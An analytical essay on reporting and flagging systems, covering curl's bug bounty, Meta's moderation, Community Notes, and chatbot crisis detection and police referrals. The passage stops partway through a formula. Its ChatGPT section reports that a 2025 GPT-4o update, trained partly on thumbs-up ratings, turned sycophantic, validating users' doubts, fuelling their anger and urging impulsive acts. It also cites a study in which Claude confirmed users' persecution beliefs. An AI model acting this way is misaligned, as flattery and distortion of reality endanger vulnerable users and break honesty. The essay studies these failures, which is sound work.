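Developers have sound reasons to exclude bias and single bad answers from bug bounties. One wrong answer shows little about how often a model makes that mistake, and evidence of bias usually requires many comparable conversations. A tendency in a model is also harder to correct cleanly than a line of code. But users then report many of the excluded problems through feedback buttons and general complaint forms, where the number of reports matters more and small groups are again at a disadvantage.

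In 2025, Longpre and colleagues, who later proposed the FLARE-AI form, suggested a broader system. Developers of general-purpose AI would accept reports of many kinds of flaw, including those outside security, on a standard form. Researchers who followed agreed rules would be protected from legal action. Reports would also go to other companies whose products might share the flaw, because many products rely on the same few models. The proposal would put bias and unsafe advice in the same queue as stolen data, but it would still need a severity scale that covered all of them.

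### Exaggerated claims and machine-written reports

Paying by severity gives reporters a reason to exaggerate it. HackerOne, the platform curl uses, also awards researchers 50 reputation points for a payment well above a programme's average and 10 for one well below it. Stenberg complained in a talk covered by LWN that "every report is labeled critical".

Exaggeration does less damage to a bounty than to a vote, because the company's reviewers set the final severity. It still wastes their time, since they must read an alarming report before they can dismiss it. Language models have made such reports very easy to produce, and curl was among the projects that suffered most publicly.

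Stenberg first tried to discourage careless reports without closing the bounty. He added a question asking reporters whether they had used AI, but after three or four honest answers they stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, who could open new accounts the next day, and shamed some in public, which helped only a little. curl ended its bounty at the end of January 2026, and its policy is now never to pay for reports.

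Ending curl's bug bounty rewards did not reduce the number of reports. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the worthless submissions had disappeared by the time curl returned to HackerOne in March, after briefly trying to handle reports elsewhere. Almost every report now used AI to some degree, but most were competent. About 15% to 16% described real vulnerabilities, and the total had doubled again. The end of the rewards may have driven away people who hoped for easy money, but AI tools were also improving quickly, so the two effects can't be separated.

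By late May, the curl project was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to *curl up 2026 summary* (Stenberg, 2026). Stenberg was spending almost all his working days on them. For each report, he had to verify the claim, judge its importance and, if it was real, write a fix and a public explanation. Most of the confirmed flaws were minor. That month the team also checked five "confirmed" vulnerabilities that an analyst had found with Anthropic's Mythos model, and accepted only one, which was of low severity.

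In July, curl's maintainers stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month. Stenberg (2026) called the pause possibly the project's best decision in a long while. No emergency arose, and the developers returned to neglected work, though he acknowledged that nobody yet knew whether attackers had benefited. A researcher at Anthropic, using the company's scanner, reported the upload flaw on 15 September. curl had published only two other high-severity vulnerabilities since 2021. The developers released the next version two weeks early to fix the flaw and 21 less serious ones. If the report had arrived in early July, it could have gone unread for weeks.

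The reports that overwhelm curl and the report that mattered most in 2026 came from the same kind of tool. Turning away machine-written reports would have excluded both, and ranking flaws by number of reports would not have helped, because one report is typically enough for each flaw. Since 26 October, the project has asked researchers to submit low- and medium-severity flaws in public, where anyone can help assess them, and has kept its private channel for high and critical ones. Stenberg says his team could quickly rate more than 90% of recent submissions below high severity.

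The change gives attackers more time to exploit minor flaws before users receive a fix. Critics also feared that a researcher might mistake a serious flaw for a minor one and publish it. Stenberg thinks this unlikely because researchers almost never understate their findings. Exaggerated reports fill his queue, so a reporter who calls a flaw minor is probably right.

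## User flags on social media

Social media users who object to a post usually flag it by clicking a button and picking a reason from a menu. Flags take so little effort that platforms receive far more than people could read, and reviewers learn much less from each one than from a bug bounty report, which has to describe a flaw well enough for someone else to reproduce it.

### The path of a flag

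When a user flags a post, the platform's software adds it to a queue. Software may settle clear cases, for instance by removing a copy of an image that reviewers have already judged. Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* describes a system that sends each remaining post to reviewers with the right language and subject knowledge, and puts the most important posts first. A reviewer then removes the post, leaves it up, or passes it to a more senior team if the case is doubtful.

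In *What is a flag for?*, Crawford and Gillespie (2014) compared the flagging tools of the main platforms and called flags "a thin form of communication". On the video service Vine, users could report a post but not give a reason. YouTube had the most detailed form at the time, with sub-menus, a timestamp field and 500 characters for an explanation. Even there, users had little room to say how serious the problem was, and they could not mark a video as disturbing but worth keeping.

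The number of flags is hard to interpret too. Only a tiny share of viewers flag a post. The others may approve of it, not care, not know that they can flag it, or doubt that flagging would help. Dividing flags by views therefore does not give the share of people who were offended.

Platforms don't remove posts just because many users flag them. YouTube kept a heavily flagged video of Neda, an Iranian woman shot during street protests in 2009, because it considered the footage newsworthy. It also reviewed reports of sexual content involving minors immediately, while reports in other categories waited in a queue. Flag counts can therefore affect the order in which reviewers see posts more than they affect the final decision.

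### Severity, spread and likelihood

Facebook's reviewers used to take reported posts in chronological order, according to Rappler. In 2020 the company, now called Meta, introduced a ranking based on how severe the harm could be, how fast the post was spreading and how likely it was to break the rules. Meta's *How We Review Content* (2020) explains that the ranking covers both posts that users report and posts that software finds.

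Meta's reason for the change counts against ranking by volume. Meta says its reviewers had spent the vast majority of their time on posts that users reported, and too much of it on posts that were minor or clearly broke no rule.

The three factors resemble the formula for expected harm. Spread stands in for exposure, and likelihood is the chance that the problem is real. Facebook predicted spread with a model trained on the view counts of past posts, and also considered trends and privacy settings, according to VentureBeat's *Facebook's redoubled AI efforts won't stop the spread of harmful content*. A post with one flag or none can now rank ahead of a post with thousands.

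Views are a poor measure of exposure when the harm falls on the person a post is about. Suppose an insulting video will get 500,000 views, and a post in a group of 200 people gives a woman's address and urges them to attack her. If the ranking multiplied severity by views, the second post would have to be 2,500 times as severe to rank equally, though a single reader may be enough to carry out the attack. Meta's public description doesn't include the weights, but it lists potential for offline harm as well as virality among the priorities, which suggests that a severe post need not be popular to get priority.

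Ranking posts by how likely they are to break the rules is a harder problem for small groups. Meta trains its software on reviewers' decisions, so a language with few reviewers probably supplies few examples. The software will then be less certain about posts in that language and may rank them too low. Reviewers would then see fewer of those posts and supply even fewer examples.

### Meta's return to user reports

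In January 2025 Meta gave user reports a larger role again. Its software would keep searching for illegal content and severe violations, such as terrorism and child sexual exploitation, but for less severe violations the company would rely more on users to report posts first. The aim was to remove fewer legitimate posts. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimates that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes.

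By the end of March, Meta had halved its mistakes in the United States, and its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) puts the later reduction at more than 75%. The digital rights group SMEX pointed out that removing fewer posts leads to fewer mistakes even if accuracy doesn't improve. Facebook acted on 3.4 million hateful posts in the first quarter of 2025, the fewest since 2018, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*.

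The share of removals that were wrong is a better test of accuracy. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) puts it at about one in ten worldwide, and Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts it at about 9% for Facebook and 8% for Instagram in mid-2026. Accuracy has improved slightly if the true starting share was one in ten, and a great deal if it was two in ten.

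Meta also publishes "prevalence", the estimated share of views that go to rule-breaking posts. Prevalence hardly changed for most types of violation, but violent and graphic content on Facebook was the main exception.

| Period | Prevalence on Facebook | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Early 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of such posts, and the effort to reduce mistakes |
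| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Mostly new training and procedures for the reviewers who label the samples |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automatic detection |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

Prevalence tripled in about 18 months, but the change in labelling makes the earlier and later figures hard to compare. Meta said that violent content rose in the second quarter of 2025 because of its own efforts to reduce mistakes, which is the clearest evidence that the new policy had a drawback.

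Outside researchers found larger increases in abuse of politicians. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used language models to classify nearly 8 million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of the US House of Representatives, six months before the change and six months after. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* (2026) reports the results:

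| Type of comment | Before | After | Per million comments, before | Per million comments, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats of violence | 1,800 | 7,600 | 820 | 1,360 |
| Targeted hate | 6,900 | 30,000 | 3,140 | 5,360 |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 7,140 | 7,130 |

The last two columns adjust for the growth in comments of all kinds, from 2.2 million to 5.6 million. Threats quadrupled, but their share of comments rose by about two-thirds, and harassment's share did not change. Meta had also begun to recommend more political content, which probably accounts for some of the growth, and the classifications were only about 79% accurate, so the study can't isolate the effect of relying on user reports. Still, a member of Congress who receives four times as many threats is in more danger, even if friendly comments have increased too.

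A similar caution applies to *Nearly Five-Fold Increase in Antisemitic Harassment on Facebook* (2025), from the Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism. Antisemitic comments on the pages of 30 Jewish members of Congress rose from 6.5 a day to almost 30, but the total number of comments rose eightfold.

Meta responded to the study of House members by saying that the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase during 2025, according to The Star's *Watchdog* (2026). Both findings could be correct. Comments to 100 politicians are a tiny share of what people see on Facebook, so abuse of those politicians could multiply without noticeably changing the overall rate, just as the myocarditis risk to young men barely showed in the all-ages rate.

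User reports did not replace the automatic searches. Automatic removals fell from 35 million to 17.2 million between the two six-month periods, while user reports of harmful content rose from 3 million to 3.5 million. Some of the lost removals would have been mistakes, but if two in ten of the original 35 million were mistakes, which is Meta's higher estimate, they explain at most 7 million of the 17.8 million drop.

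Users may not flag harmful posts because reporting is tiresome and often seems pointless. PEN America's *Shouting into the Void* takes its title from how writers and journalists describe reporting online abuse. In *Letter to Meta*, US senators Lujan, Rosen and Heinrich (2025) complained that Meta had reviewed blatantly antisemitic posts twice and found no violation either time.

In the EU, reporting illegal content to Meta took between 11 and 20 clicks. Hutchinson's *Meta streamlines reporting options for EU users* (2026) reports that the European Commission objected in October 2025 to unnecessary steps and to "dark patterns", designs that confuse or discourage users. According to The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026), the Commission made a remedy binding on 30 November. Within four months, users must be able to reach the form in two clicks, and Meta must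 drop messages that suggest consulting a lawyer first. An easier form should raise the reporting rate, but the people who most need to report may still doubt that anyone will act.

### Incitement in Myanmar

In August 2017 Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing and burning against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in the west of the country. The United Nations' Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar (2018) called an estimate of 10,000 deaths conservative. Nearly 725,000 people fled to Bangladesh within a year. The mission recommended that prosecutors investigate senior generals for genocide.

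The mission wrote that Facebook was the internet for most users in Myanmar, and that it was useful to people who wanted to spread hate. It called the company's response "slow and ineffective", partly based on its own experience. Its investigators found a post that accused a human rights defender of treason for supposedly cooperating with them. People shared the post more than 1,000 times, and commenters called for his death. The mission reported it four times through the ordinary tool, and each time Facebook replied that the post broke no rule. Facebook removed it weeks later, after the mission reached a contact at the company. Months afterwards, at least 16 copies were still circulating, and the man had received death threats.

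In a 2018 statement, *Update on Myanmar*, Facebook acknowledged that people reported bad content in Burmese at a low rate. It blamed its reporting tools, trouble displaying Burmese fonts and users' unfamiliarity with its rules. Facebook depended on those reports. In the last quarter of 2017, its own systems found only 13% of the posts it removed for hate speech in Myanmar.

Facebook had few reviewers who could judge the reports it did receive from Myanmar. A 2018 Reuters investigation found that only two spoke Burmese in early 2015. By June 2018 there were about 60 for 18 million users. Reviewers who did not speak Burmese got little help from Facebook's translation tool, which turned a Burmese call to kill every Muslim into a sentence about not having a rainbow in Myanmar.

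Facebook commissioned an assessment from BSR, a responsible-business consultancy. The assessment, published in 2018, concluded that the company had not done enough to prevent people from using its platform to incite violence, and Facebook agreed.

The evidence shows that people spread severe incitement on Facebook, that users reported little of it and that the company was badly equipped to respond. The number of deaths the posts contributed to can only be inferred. The army could organise its attacks without Facebook, and hostility to the Rohingya was much older than the platform. The mission called for an independent examination of how far posts had led to violence, and regretted that Facebook could not provide figures on hate speech for the country. It is plausible that quicker review would have saved lives, particularly where posts named individuals, but nobody has measured the effect.

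Low report volume was only part of the failure. Reviewers examined the mission's post four times and reached the wrong decision, so moving it to the front of the queue would not have helped. Facebook needed more people who understood what they were reading, and a quick way for trusted local organisations to reach them. In September 2017, several such organisations emailed Facebook about chain messages that warned Buddhists of attacks by Muslims and Muslims of attacks by Buddhists. In April 2018, they complained in a letter to Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, that the company had no proper channel for emergencies.

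Facebook later hired more Burmese speakers, reaching 99 by November 2018, and improved its automatic detection. In the third quarter of that year, its systems found 63% of the hate speech it removed in Myanmar. That is a large improvement, but the figure doesn't measure how much hate speech Facebook missed.

### Flags as a weapon

Flags can also silence the minorities they are supposed to protect. Crawford and Gillespie describe Operation Smackdown, in which bloggers organised their followers to flag pro-Muslim videos on YouTube under "promotes terrorism". The campaign ran from 2007 until at least 2011. The organisers published instructions, collected target videos in playlists and announced a target each day on Twitter.

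Twitter introduced its flag for individual tweets after a campaign against online abuse. In 2013 Caroline Criado-Perez, who had persuaded the Bank of England to put Jane Austen on a banknote, received many rape threats, and more than 120,000 people signed a petition asking Twitter to act. Weeks after the flag's introduction, white supremacists were using it to shut down feminists' accounts.

Mass flagging can get an innocent post removed even if reviewers ignore the number of flags, because they sometimes make mistakes. Suppose a reviewer wrongly removes an innocent post 5% of the time, and each flag leads to an independent review. After 20 flags, the chance of at least one wrong removal is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Reviewing the post once and applying the decision to every later flag keeps the chance at 5%. Meta similarly uses automation to avoid reviewing identical reports repeatedly. But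 this policy would also preserve a wrong decision to leave up a post, such as the one about the human rights defender.

In *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences* (2021), Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues surveyed social media users about removals of their posts and accounts, and analysed descriptions of what the platforms had taken down. Political conservatives, transgender people and Black people reported more removals than other participants.

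Participants' descriptions showed that the groups lost different kinds of posts, which the counts did not show. Conservatives' removed posts often contained misinformation, hate speech or other material that the platforms prohibit. Transgender participants often lost posts that followed the rules but that platforms had labelled as adult, and Black participants often lost posts about racism. The study relied on participants' accounts, which may leave out whatever made a post objectionable. It also measured removals, not flags, so it can't show whether hostile users, software or reviewers' prejudices caused the removals.

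### Extra review for the famous

Meta's cross-check programme gave posts by politicians, celebrities, business partners and other selected accounts extra review before removal. Ordinary users lacked this protection against mistaken removals. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up and funds to review its moderation decisions, examined the programme in a 2022 advisory opinion.

Extra review makes sense because wrongly removing a post with a huge audience affects many people. However, the posts stayed up during review, and Meta told the Board that a decision could take more than five days on average. Posts tend to get most of their views early, so the delay let harmful ones reach most of their audience. The Board found that the programme seemed to serve Meta's business interests more directly than the human rights commitments the company had cited.

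The Board recommended hiding or removing severe violations during the extra review, and giving protection to people whose speech matters for human rights, including those who aren't famous. Meta accepted many of the recommendations at least in part. It was still carrying them out in 2025, when the Board helped it improve its use of a system in which several reviewers examine the same post.

### Trusted flaggers and severity queues

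One remedy is to give more weight to reports from people with expertise. In 2014 YouTube began letting selected "super flaggers", including a counter-terrorism unit of London's police, report up to 20 videos at a time. The EU's Digital Services Act now requires platforms to give priority to notices from "trusted flaggers". National regulators award this status to organisations that have relevant expertise, are independent of the platforms and report carefully, and can withdraw it from those that stop meeting these criteria.

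A trusted flagger can get one severe report read quickly, which is what the groups in Myanmar wanted. But the system covers only illegal content and works only where a suitable organisation exists. A small language community may not have one, and monitoring abuse costs money that the law does not provide. The regulator can also choose police forces as trusted flaggers, and in a country where the authorities are hostile to a minority, giving their reports priority could make things worse for it. Meta publishes the number of removals that follow trusted flaggers' reports in the EU, but this doesn't show how many of those posts ordinary users would have reported anyway.

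Platforms can also sort flags by severity. YouTube's treatment of reports about minors is in effect an always-escalate list, like the European list of designated medical events, for which one report is enough to escalate. The weakness is that the person who flags a post chooses its category. Participants in Operation Smackdown chose terrorism, one of the most serious categories, so a severity queue would have moved their false reports forward. Software that checks the category before ranking the post can filter out some of these reports if it works in the post's language.

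### Ratings that need agreement

Another approach is to ask many users and count agreement between people who usually disagree. X, formerly Twitter, does this in Community Notes, where users write short corrections to misleading posts and rate each other's notes. Meta began testing its own version in the United States in early 2025. These systems choose which notes to display, but the same idea could rank harm reports.

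Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) explain the method in *Birdwatch*, named after the programme's original title. It estimates each rating, from 0 for unhelpful to 1 for helpful, as a sum:

Rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's quality + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The software works out all of these values from the ratings. When people on one side like a note and people on the other don't, the last term accounts for the difference, so only support shared across viewpoints raises the quality score. The published threshold for showing a note was a quality score of 0.40.

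Suppose 900 raters belong to one camp and 100 to the opposing one:

| Note | Helpful, large camp | Helpful, small camp | Simple average | Average of the two camps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 82% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

A vote would favour the first note. In a simplified version of the method, where the overall average and the raters' generosity add up to 0.3 and the camps have opposite viewpoints of equal strength, the first note has a quality of 0.2 and the second 0.45, so only the second appears. The large camp can't get a note shown by numbers alone, which protects the small camp and makes organised voting by one side much less effective.

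Requiring agreement between opposing camps fails to protect a minority when both camps share a prejudice against it. Suppose 480 raters on the left, 480 on the right and 40 members of a minority rate a note that corrects a false rumour about the minority. All 40 find it helpful, but only 30% of each main camp do. Overall, 33% of raters find the note helpful, compared with 30% if the minority is excluded, so its unanimous support hardly matters. The method summarises viewpoints on a single scale, which will mostly reflect the left-right divide because that divide explains most of the ratings. In Myanmar, hostility to the Rohingya crossed party lines, so a system that relied on agreement between political opponents could have endorsed rumours about them.

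Agreement-based rating is therefore likely to help a small group that faces hostility from one side of a wider dispute, but to hurt a group whose problems neither side recognises. For example, a coded slur may look harmless to everyone except its targets. Agreement also takes time to form, and many accurate notes never reach the threshold. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024) examined 283 misleading posts on X about the US election for which users had written accurate notes, and found that X did not show the notes to all users on 74% of the posts.

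In the second half of 2025, the Oversight Board agreed to advise Meta on extending Community Notes beyond the United States, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). One possible safeguard is to give separate weight to ratings from the group a post is about, but platforms would then have to record or guess people's ethnicity, religion or sexuality, and hostile users could pretend to belong to the group.

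## ChatGPT user ratings and rare mental health crises

Community Notes uses ratings to choose which corrections people see, but OpenAI has used them to train its chatbot, ChatGPT, which has a much wider effect. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, after training it partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It withdrew the update within days because the chatbot had begun to flatter people and agree with them too readily, a fault known as sycophancy.

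### Ratings as a reward

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the clicks affected the model. The last stage of training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt and several "reward signals" score them. Training then makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The signals can measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

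The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This was sensible because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the update weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The ratings were probably not the only cause of the sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and added fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own.

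The new version of ChatGPT validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI acknowledged that this could endanger people's mental health or encourage them to depend on it emotionally.

### A few testers against many users

Before OpenAI released the update, the model did well on the company's standard test questions. A small number of users tried it in an A/B test, which compares two versions by giving them to different people, and their ratings and usage suggested that they liked it. Experienced staff also talked to the model at length, and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

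Nobody had asked those testers to look for sycophancy, and some were more worried about the model's tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while but had no test for it in its release process. It therefore had to choose between good metrics and a few testers' impressions, and it launched the update "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model". It later said this was the wrong decision.

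The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal monitoring had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday 28 April. The restoration took about a day. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

Within days, feedback from the full user base helped expose a fault that the small test had missed. This supports relying on report volume, at least for faults that many people notice and dislike. The testers' impressions are harder to assess because OpenAI has not said how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out to be fine.

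OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before future releases and let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when A/B results looked good. It also promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This weighting should help with flattery that people tire of, but someone whose delusion the chatbot keeps confirming may stay satisfied for months.

### Why ratings miss the harm

Sharma and colleagues, whose Anthropic study found above-average ratings for potentially harmful conversations, also searched user-rated conversations for signs that harm had already occurred. The share of positive ratings was again above average where users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, but well below average where they had acted against their own values on Claude's advice. Users in the second group had often expressed regret. Low ratings can therefore reveal harm that users recognise, but a person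 who still believes a false claim has no reason to complain.

Users rated whole conversations, and the researchers could not see how the same users would have rated a more sceptical answer. So the finding doesn't prove that people preferred Claude's answers because those answers were distorting.

The researchers also classified 1.5 million ordinary Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They found a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality in 0.076% of the conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. In some, Claude treated everyday events as proof that relatives or intelligence services were persecuting the user. Signs that a user had adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048%. Some of these users ended relationships or sent confrontational messages, and most showed no regret. The true share is probably higher, since people rarely return to a chatbot to describe what happened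 next.

A language model made these classifications. Its ratings were within one level of human judges' ratings more than 95% of the time, but the scale had only four levels, so it could still have confused moderate cases with severe ones.

Companies usually train on more than raw clicks. They often build a preference model, which predicts the answers people will prefer and scores new ones. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's on 360 artificial prompts designed to invite harmful deference to the AI. Choosing the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers did not much change how often the chosen answer was harmful. Selecting answers this way is better than rewarding flattery, but it would not correct a model that already flatters.

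Even when harmed users give bad ratings, an average can hide them. Suppose 100,000 people try a new version of a chatbot, 70 of them are in a mental health crisis, and everyone rates it. If the new version turned all 70 from satisfied to dissatisfied, the share of positive ratings would fall by 0.07 percentage points. Chance would commonly produce a difference of about 0.2 points between two groups of 100,000. In practice, very few people rate anything. In Google's study of its coding assistant, roughly 2% of conversations had a rating. If 2% of the chatbot's users rated it, only one or two of the 70 would leave a rating.

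The mix of uses makes this worse. About 40% of the Claude conversations were about software development, and fewer than 1% of those had a moderate or severe potential for distortion, compared with about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. An average across all conversations gives a lot of weight to programming, where users seldom bring up paranoid beliefs.

### How many users are in crisis

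Six months after withdrawing the update, OpenAI published its first estimates of how many users show signs of a crisis. The table combines the shares in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) with a figure of 800 million weekly users from about that time.

| Signs in a given week | Share of users | Number of people | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
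| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% (including implicit signs of suicidal thoughts) |
| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) gives a newer total of more than 900 million weekly users. If the shares had stayed the same, about 630,000 of those users would show signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.35 million would show signs of suicidal planning.

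Other accounts sometimes merge these categories. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) describes the 0.07% as users with risk factors for "psychosis, mania, or suicidal ideation" and puts them at about 500,000. That figure leaves out the suicidal group, which is more than twice as large. Adding the categories together would also be wrong, because some people belong to more than one. The share of users who showed signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal planning was between 0.15% and 0.22%, or 1.2 to 1.8 million people.

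These are not counts of people whom ChatGPT harmed, because some people in any large population are in crisis and many may write to a chatbot because of it. The harm depends on how the chatbot answers, and OpenAI reported only relative improvements in its answers. An October 2025 update to GPT-5, a later model, reduced the rate of unsatisfactory answers in mental health and suicide conversations by an estimated 65%. Without the starting rate, nobody outside the company can work out how many bad answers remained.

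The share of users in crisis also determines how large a test has to be. By the rule of three, a test needs about 4,300 users for a 95% chance of including at least one person with signs of psychosis or mania, and one case would not show whether the new version had made anything worse. For an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the rate at the usual 5% significance level, each version would need about 34,000 users. Detecting a 20% increase would take about 620,000 per version. Among 800 million users, that increase would mean another 112,000 people showing these signs every week.

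OpenAI said that because conversations involving mental health crises are rare, it doesn't rely on real-world measurements alone. It also tests models on difficult conversations chosen because they are likely to produce bad answers. On more than 1,000 of these test conversations about mental health, the earlier version of GPT-5 met the company's standard 27% of the time and the new version 92%. On those about suicide and self-harm, the rate rose from 77% to 91%. Ordinary conversations are much easier, so these scores don't measure how often the chatbot fails its users.

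Like a bug bounty, this method can uncover faults that a rating average would never show, but only if someone thinks of them first. Someone must also judge which answers are good, and the clinicians who judged the GPT-5 answers agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia, killed two family members at home and then five children and a teacher at a school. About 25 others were injured, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

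OpenAI's automatic systems had flagged the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025, before the attack, and staff had reviewed it and banned it for breaking the rules on violence. Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the reviewers had not found the "credible and imminent planning" that the company required before it would contact the police. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by Edelson, a law firm with an interest in such cases, cites a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen employees had reviewed the activity, and that some wanted to tell the police but the company's leaders decided against it.

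In this case one account was enough to trigger a review, and the reviewers saw the warning signs, so the problem was not that a severe report went unread because others were more popular. Either OpenAI's threshold for acting was too high or the reviewers misjudged the case. Facebook failed in a similar way when it repeatedly refused to remove the post about the human rights defender in Myanmar.

The ban also had less effect than it seemed to. After the attacker's name became public, OpenAI found a second account that its system for spotting banned users had missed.

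British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September, claiming that "one telephone call to the RCMP [Canada's national police] could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). That is possible but far from certain. According to Israel National News, local police already knew the attacker, had visited the home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed guns. A warning from OpenAI might have led them to take the guns away again, or they might only have recorded it. Outsiders can't easily judge how strong the warning would have been because, according to the province, OpenAI has refused to share the chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*).

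O'Leary (2026) told the minister that OpenAI had loosened its criteria in the months before the letter. A user no longer had to mention the target, means and timing of an attack, and mental health and behavioural experts now helped with difficult cases. Under the new rules, the company would have referred the account to the police. OpenAI also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular reviews of the thresholds in its automatic systems. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for not alerting the police. DW reports that the province's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

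### When companies contact the police

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the procedure as of April. Software scans conversations and accounts for signs of rule-breaking or danger. Trained staff read what it flags and the surrounding conversation, then dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on. A smaller number of cases are investigated further, and their risk is assessed against set criteria. If there is an imminent and credible risk to other people, OpenAI notifies the police.

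OpenAI treats suicide differently. Under the policy it described in 2025, ChatGPT directs suicidal users to professional help and OpenAI does not report them to the police, according to Digital Watch's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's may receive an alert if reviewers see signs of acute distress. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) describes an October report that found these alerts had failed. In April, OpenAI also planned to let adults name a trusted contact it could notify.

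OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or about one for every 4.5 million of its 900 million weekly users. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison and did not say how many referrals led to arrests. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but has not committed to including these numbers.

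OpenAI already publishes detailed counts for child exploitation. Its *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to NCMEC, the American clearing house for such cases, in the first half of 2026. Child exploitation is easier to put on something like an always-escalate list because an abusive image is itself evidence of a crime, whereas a violent message could be a plan, a line from a novel or an outburst the writer soon regrets.

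Anthropic also refers users to the police. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a Florida woman who faces a felony charge after telling Claude about violent ideas. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) counts two referrals in six weeks, one over an alleged threat against the company's chief executive, and notes that Anthropic has not published a threshold for referrals. CIPPIC, a Canadian legal clinic, argues that lawmakers have not specified what AI companies must do when they detect alarming behaviour.

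### False alarms and privacy

Searching for rare events produces many false alarms, as OpenAI acknowledged when it published its estimates. Imagine that 700 in a million users show signs of psychosis or mania, and that software correctly flags 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would find 630 real cases and flag about 10,000 people by mistake, or 16 for every correct flag. Lowering the rate of wrong flags to 0.06% would make about half of the flags correct, but the software would probably miss more real cases.

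How much a mistaken flag matters depends on what happens next. If ChatGPT only answers more carefully or shows a crisis line number, a mistake does little harm, so the software can flag widely. Mistakenly sending the police to someone's home could do much more harm.

People who intend to commit an attack are much rarer than people in a mental health crisis. Suppose one in a million of 900 million weekly users is planning an attack, and the software catches all 900 of them. If it also flags one in every 1,000 other users, reviewers will have about 900,000 harmless people to consider. Reviewers who correctly dismiss 99.9% of those would still refer 900 innocent people, as many as the real attackers. OpenAI's 200 referrals in three months suggest that its reviewers set a far stricter standard, that genuine plans are rarer, or both.

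One case shows how hard it is to judge whether to report a user. A Florida financial analyst told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month, and listed the places she often went. OpenAI alerted the FBI, and he later pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation (박, 2026, *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*). He had told ChatGPT that he had bought guns, but his lawyer said he owned none. The referral still looks justified, since a man who tracks a woman's movements can be dangerous without a gun.

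Rijo describes a less clear case in Brazil, where police accused a 36-year-old farmer of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son. OpenAI had alerted the FBI, which alerted Brazil's government. The man denies the accusation and spent 54 days in custody before a conditional release. His lawyer objects that OpenAI handed over the man's messages without ChatGPT's replies. If that is true, investigators could not tell whether the chatbot had treated the conversation as fiction or encouraged him, which matters given the events of April 2025.

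Many users object to the scanning itself. Al-Sibai reported public anger after OpenAI disclosed in 2025 that staff might read threatening conversations and refer them to the police. People tell chatbots things they would not tell a friend. If they fear a visit from the police, some will stop, including people whom a good answer might have calmed or directed to help. Nobody has measured how many, but the number would grow with every widely reported mistake.

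A simple calculation shows where the disagreement lies. A referral does more good than harm if:

*p* × *s* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

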